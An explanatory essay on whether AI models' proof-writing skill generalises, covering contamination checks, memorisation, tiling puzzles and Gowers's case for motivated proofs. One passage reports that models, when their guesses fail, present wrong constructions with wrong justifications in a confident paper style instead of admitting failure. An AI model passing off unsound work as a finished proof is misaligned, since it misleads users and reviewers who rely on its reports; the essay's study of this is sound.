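# Do AI models' mathematical skills extend to new problems, and does training on published proofs hold them back?

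## Memorisation, generalisation and contamination

Large language models learn to produce text from very large collections of existing text, and they can now write correct mathematical proofs. A reader cannot tell from the proof alone whether the model worked it out or had trained on something close to it. The question is whether the model would have found the proof without a similar one in its training data.

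Models learn mathematics largely from papers and textbooks, which print finished proofs and seldom explain how anyone found them. The mathematician Timothy Gowers and others argue that training on such proofs teaches models to guess and imitate, and that models would cope better with new problems if they could produce motivated proofs, which make clear where each idea comes from.

A model that solves a well-known puzzle may be repeating a proof it has read. In one such puzzle, two diagonally opposite corners are removed from an 8×8 chessboard, and the task is to determine whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the remaining 62 squares. They cannot, because each domino covers one black and one white square, but the removed corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. The philosopher Max Black posed the puzzle in 1946,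 Martin Gardner popularised it in *Scientific American* in 1957, and many authors have retold it since. A model that gives the colouring proof has very probably read it many times, so its success is poor evidence that it could have thought of the colouring itself.

### How models learn and how researchers test them

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. The training program compares each prediction with the actual continuation and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that continuation slightly more likely. Anthropic (2026) says the training data for its Claude models includes public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which is text that other models generated. A proof can therefore reach a model through lecture notes, a forum thread or another model's retelling, even if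 the original paper is not in the training data.

Developers then train the model further, and the important part for mathematics is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. This stage needs only a way to recognise success, not human proofs, so the model can learn things that are not in the literature. Its practice problems can still overlap with test problems, as pretraining text can.

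Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, trying small cases, abandoning approaches and rechecking steps. The answer may or may not depend on this reasoning, which is generated text even though it reads like a record of how the model found the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests this dependence by corrupting a step partway through, for instance by changing a 2 to a 7, and checking whether the error carries through to the answer.

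A model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so researchers often allow several. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. A model with a 5% chance of solving each problem on any one attempt scores about 5% at pass@1 and, if its attempts are independent, 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, at pass@50. A high pass@k is of practical use only with a reliable way to pick out a correct attempt.

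For proofs, that checker can be Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which a proof is a piece of code. A person, an automated routine or an AI system finds the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks it. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare the result to a certificate in cryptography, a short object that anyone can verify efficiently. But the kernel only checks that the proof establishes the statement as written in Lean. If someone translating the chessboard puzzle removes only one corner by mistake, a valid proof will show only the trivial fact that dominoes cannot cover 63 squares. Lean's language reference describes a tool called comparator, which replays a proof through the kernel and checks that the proved statement matches the challenge statement. People still have to judge whether the challenge statement captures the original problem.

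Testers can also control for contamination by using proofs that first appeared after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data includes no text. In practice, this date is imprecise. Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* gives two for the model Claude Sonnet 4.5: January 2025, up to which its knowledge is most extensive and reliable, and July 2025, where its training data ends. A tester who relied on the earlier date might wrongly count a proof posted in March 2025 as unseen. *Dated Data* (2024) similarly distinguishes the cutoff a developer reports from the effective cutoff, which is how far the model's knowledge of a particular source really extends. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), the model's release date is the safer limit. Using that limit now rules out less usable material than it used to. For a more recent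 model, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 for both cutoffs and 1 September 2026 for the release.

### From memorisation to generalisation

The question about the missing proof has a formal version. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) defines the memorisation of a training example x as a difference between two averages:

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x)] − E[M(A(S′), x)]

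Here S ranges over random training sets that contain x, and S′ over random training sets that do not. A is the training procedure, A(S) is the model it produces from S, and M measures how well that model performs on x. Suppose models produce a certain proof 90% of the time if they were trained on it and 10% of the time if they were not. The difference is 80 percentage points, so nearly all of the success is due to memorisation. If the models not trained on the proof succeeded 85% of the time, the difference would be 5 points, and most of the models trained on it could have proved the theorem anyway.

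Memorisation means producing an answer or proof by recalling one seen in training, where the model would fail without having seen it. Generalisation means solving problems that differ from those in the training data. A lot of behaviour falls between the two. A model may recall no particular text but still apply a stock technique that it has met in hundreds of similar exercises. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) counts this as a form of memorisation if the model applies the technique without judging whether it still fits. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) describes another intermediate case, shallow generalisation, in which training on copies of some test items raises scores on the unseen items of the same test, but not on related tests.

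The formula doesn't specify what to remove. Deleting one web page with the chessboard proof would change nothing, because so many others contain it. A proper test would require a developer to delete every similar proof and train the model again, and the result would depend on how the developer defined "similar". Doing that for each theorem with a leading model would be extremely expensive, so researchers mostly use substitutes. They make the test problem less like anything published, or they search the training data for material that might have helped.

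### A ladder of novelty

Problems differ from the training data to varying degrees, as variants of the chessboard puzzle illustrate. Several of these variants come from *Tilings*, Ardila and Stanley's introduction to the mathematics of covering regions with tiles.

The smallest change to a known problem is to reword it. For example, a square courtyard has 64 slabs, drains take up two opposite corner slabs, and a builder wants to cover the rest with 31 mats, each two slabs long. The mathematics is the same, but the wording no longer mentions the chessboard's black and white squares, which are most of the proof.

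Changing the size of the board moves the problem a little further from the original. A 10×10 board without two opposite corners has 50 squares of one colour and 48 of the other, so the same colouring argument shows that 49 dominoes cannot cover it. The tester needs to choose the size carefully. A 9×9 board without the same two corners has 79 squares, and dominoes cannot cover an odd number of squares, so the problem can be solved without the colouring argument.

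A small change can also break the usual method. If one black square and one white square are removed instead of the two corners, 31 squares of each colour remain. Counting colours then can't show whether the dominoes fit, but they always do. Ardila and Stanley prove this with a closed path that visits every square of the board once. Colours alternate along the path, so the two missing squares cut it into stretches with an even number of squares, which dominoes laid end to end fill exactly. Only a few words of the question have changed, but the answer is reversed and the familiar proof no longer works. Huang and colleagues call this sort of edit a hard perturbation, and one that leaves the method intact, such as the larger board, a simple perturbation.

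Other problems call for a new combination of known methods. One example is whether 25 tiles of size 1×4 can cover a 10×10 board. The areas match, and the usual chessboard colouring doesn't rule out a covering, since every tile covers two black and two white squares. The solution uses four colours instead of two and adds an argument about odd and even numbers. Red and blue alternate along the odd rows, and green and yellow along the even rows. Every tile then covers an even number of squares of each colour, but the board has 25 of each, which is odd, so the tiles cannot cover it.

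The hardest kind of problem is one that needs a new method. An example is to arrange regular hexagons in a triangle with n along each side, and try to cover it with small triangles of three hexagons. The total number of hexagons, n(n+1)/2, has to be a multiple of 3, but this does not guarantee a covering. None exists for n = 3, which gives 6 hexagons, or n = 5, which gives 15. John Conway showed that a covering exists exactly when n leaves remainder 0, 2, 9 or 11 on division by 12. *An overview of domino and lozenge tilings* credits the method to Conway and Lagarias. It involves walking around the edge of the region, and of each tile, and writing down a letter for each step. If the tiles cover the region, any system of rules that cancels the tiles' strings of letters to nothing must also cancel the region's string. Colouring arguments correspond to systems in which the order of the letters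 does not matter. The order does matter in Conway's system, and Ardila and Stanley report a proof that no colouring argument can establish his result.

These steps measure how far a problem is from a particular model's training data, so a problem's place on the ladder changes over time. Conway's method was once new, but it now appears in surveys, and a model trained on them could answer the hexagon question from memory.

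*OMEGA* (2025), a collection of test problems, instead follows the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's account of creativity and separates three kinds of generalisation: exploratory (harder cases of a familiar type), compositional (combining skills) and transformative (using an unfamiliar strategy). *Universe of Thoughts* (2025), which also builds on Boden, describes transformational reasoning as changing the rules that determine which solutions are allowed. The hexagon proof probably fits that description, while the 1×4 tiles look more like composition.

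### Four kinds of contamination

Contamination means that test problems, their answers or the proofs that solve them appear in a model's training data or in material it can search. It takes four forms, and each needs its own check.

The simplest form of contamination is when the exact problem appears word for word in the training data. A text search will find it if the searcher has the data, which many developers keep private. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) takes 50-character strings from a test question, starting at each word, and calculates the share that appear in the text collection being searched. It labels the question clean if that share is below 20%, suspicious if it is at least 20% but below 80%, and dirty if it is 80% or more. For question-and-answer tests, it searches only for the question, because an answer may be a single number that appears in many unrelated texts.

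According to *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026), deleting exact copies leaves behind paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions and synthetic data. A paraphrase, like the courtyard with its mats, may share no long string with the original, so testers compare meanings with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate program produces from each text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the tester flags any pair whose similarity is above a chosen threshold. When Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EternalMath*, built a test from recent research papers, they filtered problems by exact string matching, then discarded any whose similarity to a public test problem was above 0.85, where 1 is the maximum. But problems with similar meanings can need different solutions. "Remove two opposite corners" and "remove one black and one white square"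 would probably get similar lists, although the proof of one is no use for the other.

A near-identical task is a different problem with practically the same solution. Examples are the 10×10 board without its corners and a general theorem about all boards with an even side. Spiesberger and colleagues use a broader term, semantic duplicate. A training item is a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second, even when the two statements look unrelated. Recognising one requires a reader who understands both tasks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) gathers candidate pairs by their overlap in wording, then has a language model read both tasks in full and compare their goals, starting conditions and constraints. This method is limited because the model sees only the pairs that the first search found. Developers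 rarely disclose such checks. In the model releases that Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed, every decontamination method that a developer named was a form of text matching.

Finally, a published proof may contain a method that carries over to the test problem. For example, the claim that bricks of size 1×2×4 cannot fill a 6×6×6 box shares neither shape nor numbers with the chessboard problem, but colouring proves it too. If the box is divided into 27 cubes of side 2, coloured alternately black and white, every brick fills equal amounts of black and white, but the box has 14 cubes of one colour and 13 of the other. Comparing the two problem statements would probably not reveal the connection, so someone who knows the literature well enough to recognise the idea has to check the proofs. *EULER* (Ren, 2026) describes one attempt, which screens recent conjectures for clues to a solution as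 well as for overlapping text, and cuts off the searchable literature at the date of each conjecture.

It is debatable whether this last form should be called contamination, since mathematicians routinely carry methods from one problem to another and get credit for it. It counts as contamination here because, although a model that adapts a published idea has done real work, it might have failed without the paper.

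A model that can search the web may find any of this material during the test, whatever its knowledge cutoff. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) grades such leaks by severity. The mildest are search results that reveal only the name of the test, and the most severe are pages that contain both the question and its answer. Evaluators can look for these leaks in the log of what the model searched and read.

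### Why a correct proof does not show its origin

Even if Lean accepts a model's proof and the formal statement is faithful to the problem, the proof does not record whether the model discovered it or recalled it. Someone who rediscovers the chessboard colouring will write much the same few sentences as someone who remembers it from Gardner's column. Resemblance to a published proof is weak evidence of recall, because independent solvers will find the same proof when a problem has one short, natural one. Models also paraphrase easily, so fresh wording is weak evidence of discovery.

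Ren therefore records whether a result is true separately from whether it is new. EULER also avoids using famous conjectures as its main test, because decades of books, papers and forum threads discuss them. When nobody outside the developer can inspect the training data, solving one does not show whether the model carried out a new search or recalled or recombined published arguments.

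## The argument that published proofs hide how they were found

Published human proofs rarely record how they were found. A textbook proof that 1×4 tiles cannot cover a 10×10 board might begin with a four-colour pattern and then move to counting squares. The reader can check every step without learning why anyone would choose four colours.

The choice of colouring can be explained in a few lines. Since the usual chessboard colouring does not help, one can look for another. It would be enough if every tile covered an even number of squares of each colour but the board had an odd number of some colour. Any pattern that repeats every two squares along the rows and down the columns meets the first condition, because a tile is four squares long and so covers two repeats. The most detailed such pattern gives each square of a 2×2 block a different colour. The board consists of 25 of these blocks,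 so it has 25 squares of each colour, an odd number.

This explanation makes the proof motivated. In a 2026 talk in Cambridge, *Towards a database of motivated proofs*, Gowers said that much of the literature is not motivated, and that this is a problem for people learning to do research and for AI systems that train on it. In an earlier note, *What library reasoning is acceptable in a motivated proof?* (2022), he compared an unexplained step to pulling a rabbit out of a hat. A clear example is a proof that needs some object and names one with no visible connection to anything in the problem so far.

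### The argument of September 2025

In a 22 September 2025 post on Gowers's Weblog, *Creating a database of motivated proofs*, Gowers argued against using such proofs as training data. He thought that having the wrong kind of data was a bigger problem for AI in mathematics than having too little.

He began by saying that mathematicians seldom mention in their papers the guesses that failed, how they worked out why each one failed, or how they changed it in response. They also omit the reasoning that came before a guess. For example, they may have looked for a non-Abelian group because they noticed that no Abelian group (one in which the order of combining two elements makes no difference) could have the property they needed. Often these omissions do no harm, because the intended readers can supply the missing thoughts. In a long proof, though, readers have to absorb definitions and lemmas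 whose use becomes clear only much later.

One of Gowers's examples is the cap-set problem, which asks how many points one can choose from an n-dimensional grid, with three positions in each direction, so that no three of them lie on a line, where lines may wrap around the edges of the grid. Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt solved it in 2016 with an argument about polynomials. They took the idea from Ernie Croot, Vsevolod Lev and Péter Pál Pach, who had used it to prove a closely related theorem. Roughly, their lemma is that if a polynomial of low degree is zero at every difference between two distinct points of a large enough set, it is also zero at the origin. The cap-set problem doesn't mention polynomials. Yet Gowers reports that the polynomial simply appears in the statement of Lemma 1 of their paper, and that the only preparation is a remark in the introduction that they use the polynomial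 method. A model that trains on the paper can learn that the lemma works, but not how the three mathematicians thought of it or what they tried before.

The mathematician David Bessis describes a similar gap in his own work in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026). He calls his second-best theorem shockingly easy to prove, since it takes only a few pages of group theory once the preliminaries are right, and the preliminaries are even easier. But the creative process left him too drained to tidy up the paper for publication. The hard part was finding the right setting, and readers of the finished text see only the easy steps that followed.

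Gowers argued that a model trained on published proofs will learn to guess and check. It can write the routine parts of a proof because it has seen many like them. When the proof needs something less routine, such as a group with an unusual property or a lemma that splits the problem in two, the model proposes a complete candidate, tests it, and tries another if the test fails. Papers make this look like the normal way to work because they present a finished construction and then verify it.

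Guess and check often works. Gowers was surprised by how easily models found objects with properties that are hard to satisfy, though their answers gave him the impression that the models had seen the technique before. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) gives a similar account of how an AI system found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about which polynomial maps have polynomial inverses. The system seems to have combined a learned intuition about where to look with an extensive computer search.

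According to Gowers, when none of a model's guesses work, it often does not report failure. Instead, it imitates the style of a paper, introducing an unexplained construction and then arguing that it works. He found on close reading that these arguments are wrong. He also thought they would be hard to remove through training, because a wrong construction with a wrong justification looks much like a right one.

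A correct proof and a wrong one can differ by as little as one word. Suppose someone colours the diagonals of the 10×10 board in rotation with four colours, observes that every 1×4 tile covers one square of each colour, and concludes that no covering exists because the board has 26 squares of one colour and 24 of another. That proof is correct. Now suppose they colour the columns instead, again claim that every tile covers one square of each colour, and reach the same conclusion because the board has 30 squares of one colour and 20 of another. This proof is wrong, because an upright tile covers four squares of a single colour. The same reasoning would show that the tiles cannot cover a board with 4 rows and 10 columns, but ten upright tiles cover it.

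The mathematician Terence Tao makes the general point in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) that generative AI optimises for output that looks satisfactory, not for the property that the output should indicate. But this is a problem only for training that judges proofs by how they look. A checker such as Lean would reject the claim about upright tiles, and reinforcement learning can use that rejection. Gowers did consider AlphaProof, which relies on reinforcement learning. He thought that much of his argument applied to it too, for slightly different reasons, but gave no details.

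From these premises he concluded that progress would probably level off. Models would become very good at questions that a mathematician with the right expertise and good instincts would find reasonably straightforward, but would struggle with research problems, which are almost by definition not straightforward for experts. He allowed that a model might still spot relatively easy arguments that the experts had missed.

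The exception makes the prediction hard to test. Many proofs look easy once someone has found them, so someone who predicts the plateau could explain almost any success by saying that experts had missed an easy argument. A fair test needs to judge a problem's difficulty by evidence from before it was solved, such as how many specialists had tried it and for how long.

### From a plateau to a missing "nose"

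Gowers revised his assessment of the models within eight months. In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, posted on 8 May 2026, he described giving the model some questions by the mathematician Mel Nathanson about sets of k whole numbers. Adding every pair of numbers in such a set, including each number to itself, can produce any number of distinct sums from 2k − 1 to k(k + 1)/2. Nathanson had shown that numbers below 2ᵏ are enough to reach every value in this range. In about 17 minutes, ChatGPT replaced 2ᵏ with a bound proportional to k². For sets of 20 numbers, this lowers the limit from about a million to a fixed multiple of 400.

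Both constructions combine evenly spaced numbers with a Sidon set, a set whose pairwise sums are all different. Nathanson's inductive argument, when worked through, seems to use the powers of 2 as its Sidon set, and ChatGPT used a more compact one that was already well known. Swapping one for the other is obvious only once someone has recognised the Sidon set in Nathanson's argument, and Gowers could not tell whether ChatGPT had done so.

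The model then worked on sums of h numbers at a time, and improved the bound from exponential in k to polynomial in k. It extended the methods of Isaac Rajagopal, an MIT student, who said its key idea was completely original as far as he could tell, and that he would have been very proud to come up with it after a week or two. His assessment is hard to reconcile with the view that models can only do mathematics that experts find straightforward. Gowers compared the result to a reasonable chapter of a combinatorics PhD, but added that it relied very heavily on Rajagopal's ideas.

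By the time Gowers posted *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* on 12 August 2026, OpenAI had announced solutions to ten major problems. Gowers no longer predicted that models would plateau at problems experts find straightforward, and asked instead what kind of problem might still favour people. He started from the observation that models clearly know a great deal of mathematics and work fast enough to make many failed attempts. Those strengths suit problems that can be solved by trying many ideas, none of them especially new, until one works. As some support, he cited experts who were amazed by a solution at first, then decided that a specialist with the right small hint could have found it quite easily.

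Models might lack a "nose", his word for the ability to tell whether an approach is getting anywhere. A mathematician with a good nose can abandon poor lines of attack early. Looking for an object by running through a stock of standard examples takes little judgement, but it takes more to begin the proof with the object unspecified and collect the properties it will need along the way. The reasoning that leads to four colours for the 1×4 tiles is a small example of the second method.

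Gowers based his doubts on his own conversations with ChatGPT 5.6 Pro. The model often suggested approaches that seemed promising until he thought about them carefully. It also reported that it had reduced the question to a narrower one, which was encouraging until it had happened five times without obvious progress. He presented this only as his impression of one model. He argued that larger models might not automatically learn to sense which directions are promising, because their training data contains few examples of fruitful and fruitless directions, which authors leave out, and because their speed removes the incentive to rule out unpromising ones.

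A simple calculation, which is not in his post, shows how much pruning could matter. Suppose a proof takes 12 steps with 10 options at each, and only one sequence of choices works. There are 10¹², or a trillion, sequences to try. Someone who can pick out the 2 most promising options at every step has only 2¹², or 4,096, to try. A system that can try a million sequences but never prunes can cover every possibility for only 6 steps, and each further step needs ten times as many attempts. If it kept 2 options at each step, a million attempts would cover 19 steps.

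Speed also allows a system to succeed with poorer judgment about which steps are promising. A person with time for about 4,000 attempts must narrow the choices to 2 per step in the 12-step problem. A system with a million attempts can keep 3, since 3¹² is 531,441, and on problems of up to 6 steps it doesn't need to prune at all. If most of its practice problems are that short, training puts little pressure on it to prune better. The weakness appears only when proofs get longer. At 20 steps, keeping 3 options gives about 3.5 billion sequences, while keeping 2 gives about a million.

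Pruning has to be accurate as well as severe. If the right option survives each cut 90% of the time, it survives all 12 only about 28% of the time. This calculation simplifies real searches, in which several routes may lead to a proof and a failed attempt may show which step to change.

The claim about incentives is probably the weaker of Gowers's two reasons. No system has unlimited attempts, and a model with a fixed budget solves more problems if it gives up on hopeless approaches sooner. Training that rewards success within a budget therefore already encourages this to some extent. Whether it does so enough depends on how hard the practice problems are, and Gowers suggested changing the rewards so that a model loses credit for exploring too many dead ends.

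### What models can learn despite the omissions

Models also train on lectures, forum discussions and expository writing from the web, some of which explains what papers leave out. Grant Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, discusses such writing in *If math is more than proof* (2026). In what he calls a motivated explanation, the author introduces a new construction only after establishing the problem it addresses, and may start with an idea that is not quite right. One form is "discovery fiction", the writer Michael Nielsen's term, in which a simple but wrong solution breaks down, the author repairs it, and a new problem appears. Sanderson's other examples include the introductions to more than two dozen fields of research in Part IV of the *Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, which Gowers edited.

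Some published writing does include the reasoning that proofs leave out, but it is scarcer than finished proofs, and Sanderson wrote partly to complain that mathematicians treat exposition as second-class work. Discovery fiction also gives a cleaned-up route with a few instructive mistakes, but leaves out the dozens of dead ends that might teach a model when to abandon an approach. Even honest recollection has limits, since Gowers observes that people can forget where an idea came from within seconds of having it.

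A model may also learn to reconstruct the reasoning that authors leave out, because pretraining rewards accurate prediction. Someone who has worked out that the tile problem needs a pattern repeating every two squares can predict that the proof will use four colours before reading it. A model that could work this out would predict proofs better than one that knew only what proofs look like. Gowers allows for this possibility when he says that a nose may emerge from the way developers train models.

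But training a model to predict proofs probably does little to make it reconstruct how the author found the main idea. Only a few words of a proof introduce that idea, and the rest is easier to predict once they have appeared. A model also does a limited amount of computation before each piece of text, too little to repeat weeks of an author's work. Prediction could plausibly teach short leaps, like the four colours, more readily than long ones, like the polynomials of Croot, Lev and Pach.

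One objection to this argument is that human students read the same tidy papers and still learn to do research. Gowers raised it himself, and answered that people learn largely by doing. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He failed, but he discovered how the differences between successive powers behave, and later understood that topic much better as a result. If people learn this way, the argument applies less to models trained with reinforcement learning, which also learn from their own attempts, including the failures that nobody publishes.

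Models also owe much of their success to published mathematics. Leslie Ann Goldberg, a computer scientist at Oxford, writes in *Mathematics and AI* (2026) that a key reason is that they have taken in the entire body of past work, which no human can do. Over decades, mathematicians restate a result in its natural generality, replace its first proof with a better one and connect it to neighbouring results. Tao calls this process canonicalisation and says that AI's success depends crucially on the theories the process has produced, because they are the training data.

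The polishing that removes the search therefore also gives models a compact stock of techniques to reuse. Tao sees a cost as well. He encourages authors to describe their false starts, and points out that an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark shows readers where the difficulty lies. His view is compatible with the September 2025 argument in which Gowers called the existing data very suitable for guess and check. It also fits the report in Castelvecchi's *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (2026) that systems were still mostly reusing techniques from the literature. But Tao's remark rules out the cruder claim that models would do better without published proofs. The useful comparison is between a model trained on the existing literature and one also trained on accounts of how mathematicians found the proofs.

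### What the argument predicts

The plateau that Gowers predicted in 2025 has not happened. Models have gone far beyond problems that experts find straightforward. The clearest example came in November 2026, when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, as Yates (2026) recounts in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. By September, Gowers had already accepted that models could prove interesting theorems without the insights into human proof-finding that his research group was looking for.

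The August version is harder to refute. As The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* points out, it does not predict that models will stall, and Gowers expects them to keep improving quickly. It concerns how they succeed and which problems might hold out longest. Together with the claim about training data, it leads to several expectations that evidence could contradict:

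- The problems that models solve should mostly yield to known techniques, perhaps in new combinations. Those that resist should need long chains of choices with little early sign of success.
- Extra attempts should help much more with short searches than with deep ones. Without pruning, going from a million attempts to a billion adds only three steps in the calculation with 10 options.
- Errors in failed proofs should cluster in unexplained constructions and their justifications, more than in routine calculation.
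- Accounts of how mathematicians found their proofs should improve a model's results on new problems more than the same quantity of conventional proofs. If a careful experiment found no such gain, the claim that models have the wrong kind of data would lose most of its force.
- Rewards that penalise dead ends, or taking the answer from the literature, should change which kinds of problem a model can solve.

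Gowers also said he would be convinced that models had cleared the hurdle if one produced a proof that surprised him as much as the cap-set solution did in 2016. That solution used a method utterly different from anything he had thought of trying, and other mathematicians hurried to understand what else the method could do. But a model's surprising idea might come from a paper that the experts have not read, so he suggested testing weaker models, partly shielded from the literature, on a carefully designed set of problems to see what the solved problems have in common.

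Experts also have to understand a proof before its method can surprise them. Alpöge released the Riemann proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. McBurnett (2026) notes in *After the heroes* that no human has read all of them, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

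## Proofs built from explainable steps, and why they might transfer

Training a model on motivated proofs requires a way to tell which proofs are motivated. The mathematician George Pólya's 1949 article "With, or without, motivation?" showed that a proof can be correct and still fail to satisfy its reader. According to Morris's *Motivated Proofs*, Pólya suggested that readers want to see that each step is correct and how it advances the argument. Morris adds that they also want to see where the step came from, which the four-colour proof for the 1×4 tiles does not show.

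In *Announcing an automatic theorem proving project* (April 2022), Gowers set out to write programs that find proofs the way people do. He called the approach "good old-fashioned" AI, in which researchers study how people do a task until they understand it well enough to program it. The approach needed no training data. Gowers did want a collection of plausible accounts of how somebody might have had an idea that seems to come from nowhere, but its purpose was to help people study how mathematicians find proofs with so little backtracking. He discouraged large searches unless a human mathematician would have to make them too.

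In *Data for Mathematical Copilots*, Frieder, Bayer and colleagues (2024), including Gowers, call for training datasets that record the work that precedes a finished proof, including literature searches, hunts for counterexamples and the routine sequences of tasks that specialists follow. They suggest transcribing lectures and seminars, where mathematicians say things that they leave out of papers. They also recommend a collection of theorems, each with a motivated and an unmotivated proof, and a questionnaire in which the makers of a dataset state whether its proofs are motivated and who confirmed this.

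### The structured motivated proof

To capture how a proof can be found, Gowers's group uses the structured motivated proof, which a user generates entirely by a fixed set of standard moves. By September 2025 Gowers had decided against simply inviting mathematicians to describe how they found their proofs, because people forget, an idea that is obvious to one person is not obvious to another, and contributors would mean different things by "motivated". Such accounts can also focus on the person who found the proof and neglect the mathematical reasons that made it possible to find.

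Each move acts on a proof-discovery state, a formal description of a user's progress partway through a problem. The state contains the questions the user has asked, the results they have proved and the logical links between them, such as one question being a special case of another. At any moment the user focuses on one question, which usually consists of some hypotheses and a target.

Some moves are ordinary logic, such as deducing Q(x) from P(x) and the rule that P always implies Q. Another move, library extraction, adds a known theorem to the hypotheses, but only if the theorem is an obvious one to think of. Gowers's rule of thumb is that the theorem should be among the first things ChatGPT suggests in response to a prompt that doesn't give the answer away. He told ChatGPT that he had a function f on the real numbers and wanted to prove that f(z) = 1 for some z. Its second suggestion was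 the intermediate value theorem, which says that a continuous function takes every value between any two of its values, so extracting that theorem counts as obvious.

The rules are strictest when the target is to show that some object exists. In Lean, a user would normally type in a suitable object and check it. In Gowers's system, the user can only choose something that is already in the state, or an extreme case such as the smallest or simplest candidate. Otherwise the user starts the proof with a metavariable, a placeholder for an object to be chosen later, and notes each property the proof requires the object to have. If the proof reaches its end, the user still has to find an object with those properties, which with luck is easier than the original problem.

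A user who is stuck can also ask a more general or more specific related question. Dropping a hypothesis to see whether the result still holds is a legitimate generalisation. Replacing "twice differentiable" with the much weaker "upper semicontinuous" is not legitimate, because the user would have to explain why that condition came to mind.

The software enforces all this by preventing users from typing in data. They can select expressions on the screen, click buttons, choose from short menus, and accept or reject obvious suggestions. To use a particular formula, they have to generate it from what is already there. In an early sketch from 2022, Gowers went further and proposed that when several theorems fitted a request, the program should show random numbers instead of their names, so that users couldn't use knowledge the program lacked.

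The prototype Gowers described in 2025 relied on a language model to carry out the moves and a person to check for mistakes, so its proofs were not formally verified. His group was also working on a version connected to Lean. In January 2026, Jovan Gerbscheid, also at Cambridge, presented a related tool in *Writing proofs by clicking*. A user can build a Lean proof with it without typing any commands or lemmas.

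Gowers hoped to have the interface ready by the end of 2025. His initial target was about 1,000 entries within two years, which he called quite ambitious. On 31 March 2026, he demonstrated a working prototype, built mainly by Anand Tadipatri, but it was "very preliminary" and lacked many of the features it would need. As of mid-August 2026, no post title on Gowers's Weblog announced that the platform had opened to contributors. The project therefore looks late, and the database cannot yet provide evidence for or against the idea behind it.

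### A worked example: choosing delta

Proving that the function x² is continuous at 3, a standard first-year exercise, shows what the moves do. Continuity here means that x² stays as close to 9 as we like if x is close enough to 3. In symbols, for every ε > 0 there must be a δ > 0 such that |x² − 9| < ε whenever |x − 3| < δ.

A textbook proof might begin, "Let δ = min(1, ε/7)," and then check that this works. If x is within 1 of 3, then x + 3 is less than 7, so |x² − 9| = |x − 3| × |x + 3| is less than (ε/7) × 7, which is ε. Every step is correct, but the 7 appears before the proof gives a reason for it.

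The motivated version leaves δ as a metavariable and starts on the proof:

- The only thing known about x is that |x − 3| is less than δ, so it would help to find x − 3 inside x² − 9. Factoring gives x² − 9 = (x − 3)(x + 3).
- The factor x − 3 is under control, but x + 3 could be enormous if x were far from 3. The proof therefore needs x to stay near 3, and the simplest way to arrange that is to require δ ≤ 1.
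- Now x lies between 2 and 4, so x + 3 is less than 7, and |x² − 9| is less than 7δ.
- The target is to get below ε, so the proof also needs 7δ ≤ ε, or δ ≤ ε/7.

The two requirements are δ ≤ 1 and δ ≤ ε/7, and min(1, ε/7) is the largest number that meets both. This version also shows which parts of the answer are arbitrary. Requiring δ ≤ 2 instead would give x + 3 < 8 and lead to δ = min(2, ε/8), which works just as well.

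Now suppose the task is to prove that x³ is continuous at 2, where its value is 8. A student who remembers only the formula δ = min(1, ε/7) will fail. For ε = 1, the formula allows x = 2.14, but 2.14³ is about 9.80, which differs from 8 by more than 1. The same steps still work, starting with factoring x³ − 8 = (x − 2)(x² + 2x + 4). If δ ≤ 1, then x is between 1 and 3, so the second factor is less than 9 + 6 + 4 = 19. Hence |x³ − 8| is less than 19δ, and the student can choose δ = min(1, ε/19).

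The same steps work for every polynomial p at every point a. The difference p(x) − p(a) has x − a as a factor, and the other factor stays below some number M in absolute value when x is within 1 of a, so we can take δ = min(1, ε/M). A store of finished proofs would need a separate entry for each polynomial at each point.

Knowing the reason for a step also helps when the usual routine fails. For the function 1/x at the point 1/2, first requiring δ ≤ 1 doesn't work, because x could then be 0 or very close to it. Someone who has only memorised that step is stuck, but someone who knows it was there to control the other factor can see what to change. Here |1/x − 2| = 2|x − 1/2|/|x|, so x has to stay away from 0. Requiring δ ≤ 1/4 keeps x above 1/4 and 1/|x| below 4, which leads to δ = min(1/4, ε/8).

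### The case for transfer

The general argument is that new problems resemble old ones more in the moves that solve them than in their finished proofs. The answers ε/7 and ε/19 are largely unrelated, but the same short list of moves produces both. A model that learned these moves and when to use each could combine them in orders that no paper contains. It would need fewer proofs to learn from and depend less on having seen a problem much like the new one.

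Frieder and colleagues conjecture a version of this and give two reasons. Most published results are not fully motivated, so a model that can recognise this is less likely to repeat its training data blindly. Requiring motivation also limits brute-force search, so performance depends more on reasoning and less on computing power.

If a model isn't allowed to guess thousands of formulas, we learn more about its reasoning when it succeeds, but the restriction doesn't by itself help it solve more problems and could easily make it solve fewer. Any improvement would have to come from training on accounts that never resort to guess and check, though Gowers accepts that a model might have trouble unlearning its existing habits.

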